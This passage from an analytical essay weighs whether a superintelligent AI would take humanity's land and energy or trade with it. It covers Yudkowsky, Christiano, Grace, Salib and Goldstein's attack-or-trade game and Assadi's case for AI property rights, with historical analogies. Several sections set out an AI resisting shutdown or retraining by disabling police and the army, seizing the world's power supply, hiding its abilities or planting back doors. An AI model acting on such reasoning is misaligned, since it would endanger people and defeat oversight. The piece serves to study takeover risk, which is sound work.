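Arnault does give money away. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay put his donations at around $100 million, which is less than a thousandth of his wealth but would cover a $77 bill 1.3 million times. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it might leave them the sunlight because it would lose so little by doing so.

Yudkowsky answers that the generosity has to be for you in particular. According to another reader, an earlier version of the thread used Bill Gates as its example, saying that he gives to charity for his own purposes, which don't include sending you money. In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could have bought.

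People would be asking to keep something they already have, though, rather than asking for a random gift. One reader suggested a different comparison, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and expands it until it makes $170 billion. If you then asked him for $77 a year so that you didn't starve, he would probably agree. The reader accepted that a superintelligence might not.

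Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended slight concern in more detail. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want, and since humans are the only example we have of a smart mind, he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. If an AI had the Sun's entire output, a millionth of it would be about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth would be less than Earth's sunlight, but still nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies run on. Even so, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

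Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and that most of them wouldn't keep people alive and well. An AI might grant people's careless wishes, or reshape people into something it liked better, as he suspects we would do with a young alien species. It would also have to care enough to give up the resources needed to keep people alive. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but that air and food would become expensive once it started taking Earth apart.

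This dispute is about whether an AI would be indifferent to people, which Yudkowsky doesn't try to settle in the thread. He says he is refuting only the argument from the size of the solar system. If an AI did care about people, the solar system's size would hardly matter, because 800 gigawatts is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. He believes AI companies don't know how to build an AI that cares, but he calls that "a different and longer argument".

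## Could the cost of force or the value of property rights make trade the better choice?

Even an AI that cared nothing for people would leave them their land if it would lose more than it gained by taking the land. Some writers accept that AIs could rob people but argue that the AIs would be better off not doing so. People might be worth more to an AI as trading partners than their resources would be without them, a war might destroy too much, or theft might endanger the AI's own property.

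### Ants and mosquitoes

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that she thinks the reason is that we can't tell ants what we want, and that they may be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes, not that they are weak. AIs and people, by contrast, can talk to each other. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks, and we can't get most of it from them by force. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and might work for $5. Judging by how fast a colony of meat ants strips a carcass, they could clear about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

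A commenter in a 2025 online debate about comparative advantage made a similar point about mosquitoes. People could offer them stored blood from cattle or pigs if they stopped biting anyone. Exterminating them would be very difficult and could damage the environment, so the deal would be cheaper even for someone who placed no value on a mosquito's life. The only obstacle is that mosquitoes can't make agreements. The commenter added that the deal might remain cheaper as technology improved, since the cost of blood could fall as fast as the cost of extermination.

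But people would have to supply the blood every year, and would pay for extermination only once. Mosquitoes also have little that people want, whereas people occupy land and consume energy that an AI could use for other things. Grace's ants would find work only because nobody can yet build better ones, as Tessa says in Yudkowsky's story. Grace concedes that people may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, but adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way.

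Being able to communicate doesn't always lead to trade, either. Dogs understand commands and work for food, but people own them, breed them for obedience and often kill those that attack someone. Anyone who can understand an offer can also understand a threat. We can't threaten an ant into cleaning a pipe, but slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and used threats to make them work.

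### A choice between attack and trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could give AIs a reason to trade rather than use force. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers AIs that have different goals from people, can plan, and are roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin. Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that built it. The company will want to shut it down or retrain it, because the AI uses expensive computing power for its own ends. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and to disable the police and the army too, since they would probably side with the company.

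In their model, each side either attacks, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

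A promise never to delete the AI may not be enough to prevent war. People would still make it work for them, and would have to treat it well enough that obeying was better for it than fighting. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to achieve that, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

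Salib and Goldstein argue that courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. They would therefore let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue anyone who harms them. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading unless one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

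Even then, a side that expects an attack should attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, to signal that they intend to trade. They cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In neither case could one side manufacture replacements for the other, as a superintelligence might be able to.

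### What seized resources earn

The model counts the gains from trade in every round but the gains from seizure only once. Land and power stations produce something every year, whoever owns them. Suppose that the AI keeps the 5,000 it seizes and also earns an income from it:

| Income from seized resources, per round | Rounds before trade overtakes seizure |
|---|---|
| none | 1,667 |
| 0.03% | 3,334 |
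| 0.05% | about 10,000 |
| 0.06% or more | never |

Impatience has a similar effect. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that if the players valued later gains less, trade would generally just need more rounds to become the better choice. That is true only if the players are very patient. If an AI valued each round 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade would be worth only 3,000 to it, so it would attack.

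In one respect the model understates the value of trade, because it leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets from its own resources in peacetime. Counting this cuts the AI's gain from attacking to 2,000, and seizure then remains the better choice over any number of rounds only if resources earn at least 0.15% a round. If a round lasts a day, that is about 55% a year, which few investments earn. If it lasts a year, almost any farm or power station would do better. The result therefore depends on how much a year of trade with people is worth to an AI, compared with what their land and energy could earn for it in that time. Both gains recur every round, but the losses from war occur only once, so a long future favours whichever option earns more per round.

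Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade with people could stay valuable. AIs might at first trade with people for their resources, but once the AIs had those, only human labour would give them a reason to continue. People may stay better than AIs at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, for longer than expected. Once that lead is gone, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. For example, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might give people a vaccine formula in return for maintaining its servers, so that it could save its computing power for finding primes.

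Like Smith, they accept that this wouldn't work if energy were what limited the AI. They write that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also expect trade to become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because an AI's time or computing power would be worth more. But anything it seized could also become more valuable, and in Armstrong's example greater efficiency raised only the value of seizure.

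### What a war would cost

An AI could also lose more from a war than it gained. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. Fighting would give each side 40% of the original resources on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that.

This protects people less as AIs get stronger. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect to get 76%, so people could keep at most 24% in a peaceful deal. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed only 1%, people could keep at most 1%.

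A tiny share might be enough for humans to live on. If an AI already had all the Sun's light except what reaches Earth, it would not be worth risking even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that light to take Earth's share. But leaving people alone would also be risky if they might build a rival AI, and attacking might become less risky if the AI waited.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AIs would still lose a lot by going to war with humans. One is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. These measures would deter only an AI that couldn't disable them first.

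Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal wouldn't restrain what they call high-power AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to fall into this category, and that some superintelligences might not be powerful enough. One that could enclose the Sun, as in Yudkowsky's essay, probably would be. Rights might also help a weaker AI become that powerful by letting it accumulate wealth, so Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons.

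### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

People's safety might not depend on their labour. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who fear losing what they have stop working and investing. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin backed away from these policies within a few years. Assadi argues that AIs with property would have the same reason to respect people's property, even if people did no work and lived on their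 investments.

This argument requires many AIs that can't fully trust one another, because a single dominant AI would have nobody to reassure. Assadi considers such an AI unlikely because he gives only a 5–10% chance that AIs will improve their own software in a runaway process. He also doubts that separate AIs could act as one, since they might hide their abilities or break their promises. Even if they jointly built another AI to enforce an agreement, one of them could secretly give it a back door.

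But AIs could agree on rules that left people out if they were confident that the confiscation would stop at people. A rule that only AIs may own property could provide that confidence, because the boundary is clear. Human law has a similar boundary, so people can take land from wild animals without making their neighbours fear for their houses. Optimists sometimes compare humanity's future to that of pensioners, who keep a great deal of property they could hardly defend by force. But younger people expect to rely on the same protection when they grow old, which gives them a reason to uphold it that AIs wouldn't have.

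Assadi asks why AIs would unite against people when they could form alliances that included some people and excluded some AIs. He notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the man's property is safe. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make them more likely to unite against people, just as slavery united slaves against free people.

His argument is strongest if AIs and people own property together, such as shares in the same companies, because confiscating the human shares could disrupt businesses that AIs depended on. If AIs took people's property because people had become useless, older AIs might also worry about losing their own when newer ones replaced them. They would have less to fear if the only reason was that the owners were human.

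### Furs and farmland

Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans as people whom Ricardo's law didn't protect, but their history with Europeans includes trade as well as seizure. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for a long time, and wampum (shell beads) was legal currency in Massachusetts for a while. Settlers also bought large areas of land.

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney modelled when settlers and Native Americans would fight over land and when they would negotiate. According to an article in The American Conservative, the choice in their model depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. War becomes more likely when better weapons lower one side's cost of fighting, and a deal becomes more likely when clear land rights that other tribes recognise lower the cost of negotiating.

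The record roughly fits. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and war later became the usual way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next thirty years. It links the change to the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The frontier was also moving west, so the timing alone can't show how much the army mattered.

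The treaties were not always free exchanges. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a model of the negotiations and concluded that the US government used its military strength to pay less for Native American land. A count of treaties and battles can therefore make relations look more voluntary than they were. If AIs gained a similar advantage in strength, people might still sell them land peacefully, but at lower prices because the AIs could take it by force.

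The outcome also depended on what the stronger side wanted. Fur traders depended on Native American hunters, while farmers wanted the land. The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, lived unusually peacefully beside the Mi'kmaw people for more than a century. They farmed mostly salt marshes they had drained, so they competed with their neighbours for relatively little land. In 1755, British forces began deporting the Acadians.

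The Cherokee are a difficult case for Assadi. He describes how Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged them to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Many did, and the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's government took their land in the 1830s and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was costly for Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars got worse. That may be right, but property remained secure enough among the settlers for their economy to keep growing. Assadi also says that the government lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Human property could face the same problem if most AIs respected it but couldn't stop the rest.

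Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have been profitable. Settlers wanted the island for sheep and had convicts to work for them. They killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in a short war, and the colonial government exiled most of the survivors. Most of those exiled to Flinders Island died there. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but George Augustus Robinson, working for the government, persuaded many of the survivors to leave. Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians died out, but their descendants live in Tasmania today.

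Assadi infers from this history that people would be in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if AIs joined human institutions gradually. Tasmania fits the first claim. North America supports the second less well, because Europeans and Native Americans had been trading and making treaties for about two centuries when Jackson's government removed the Cherokee.
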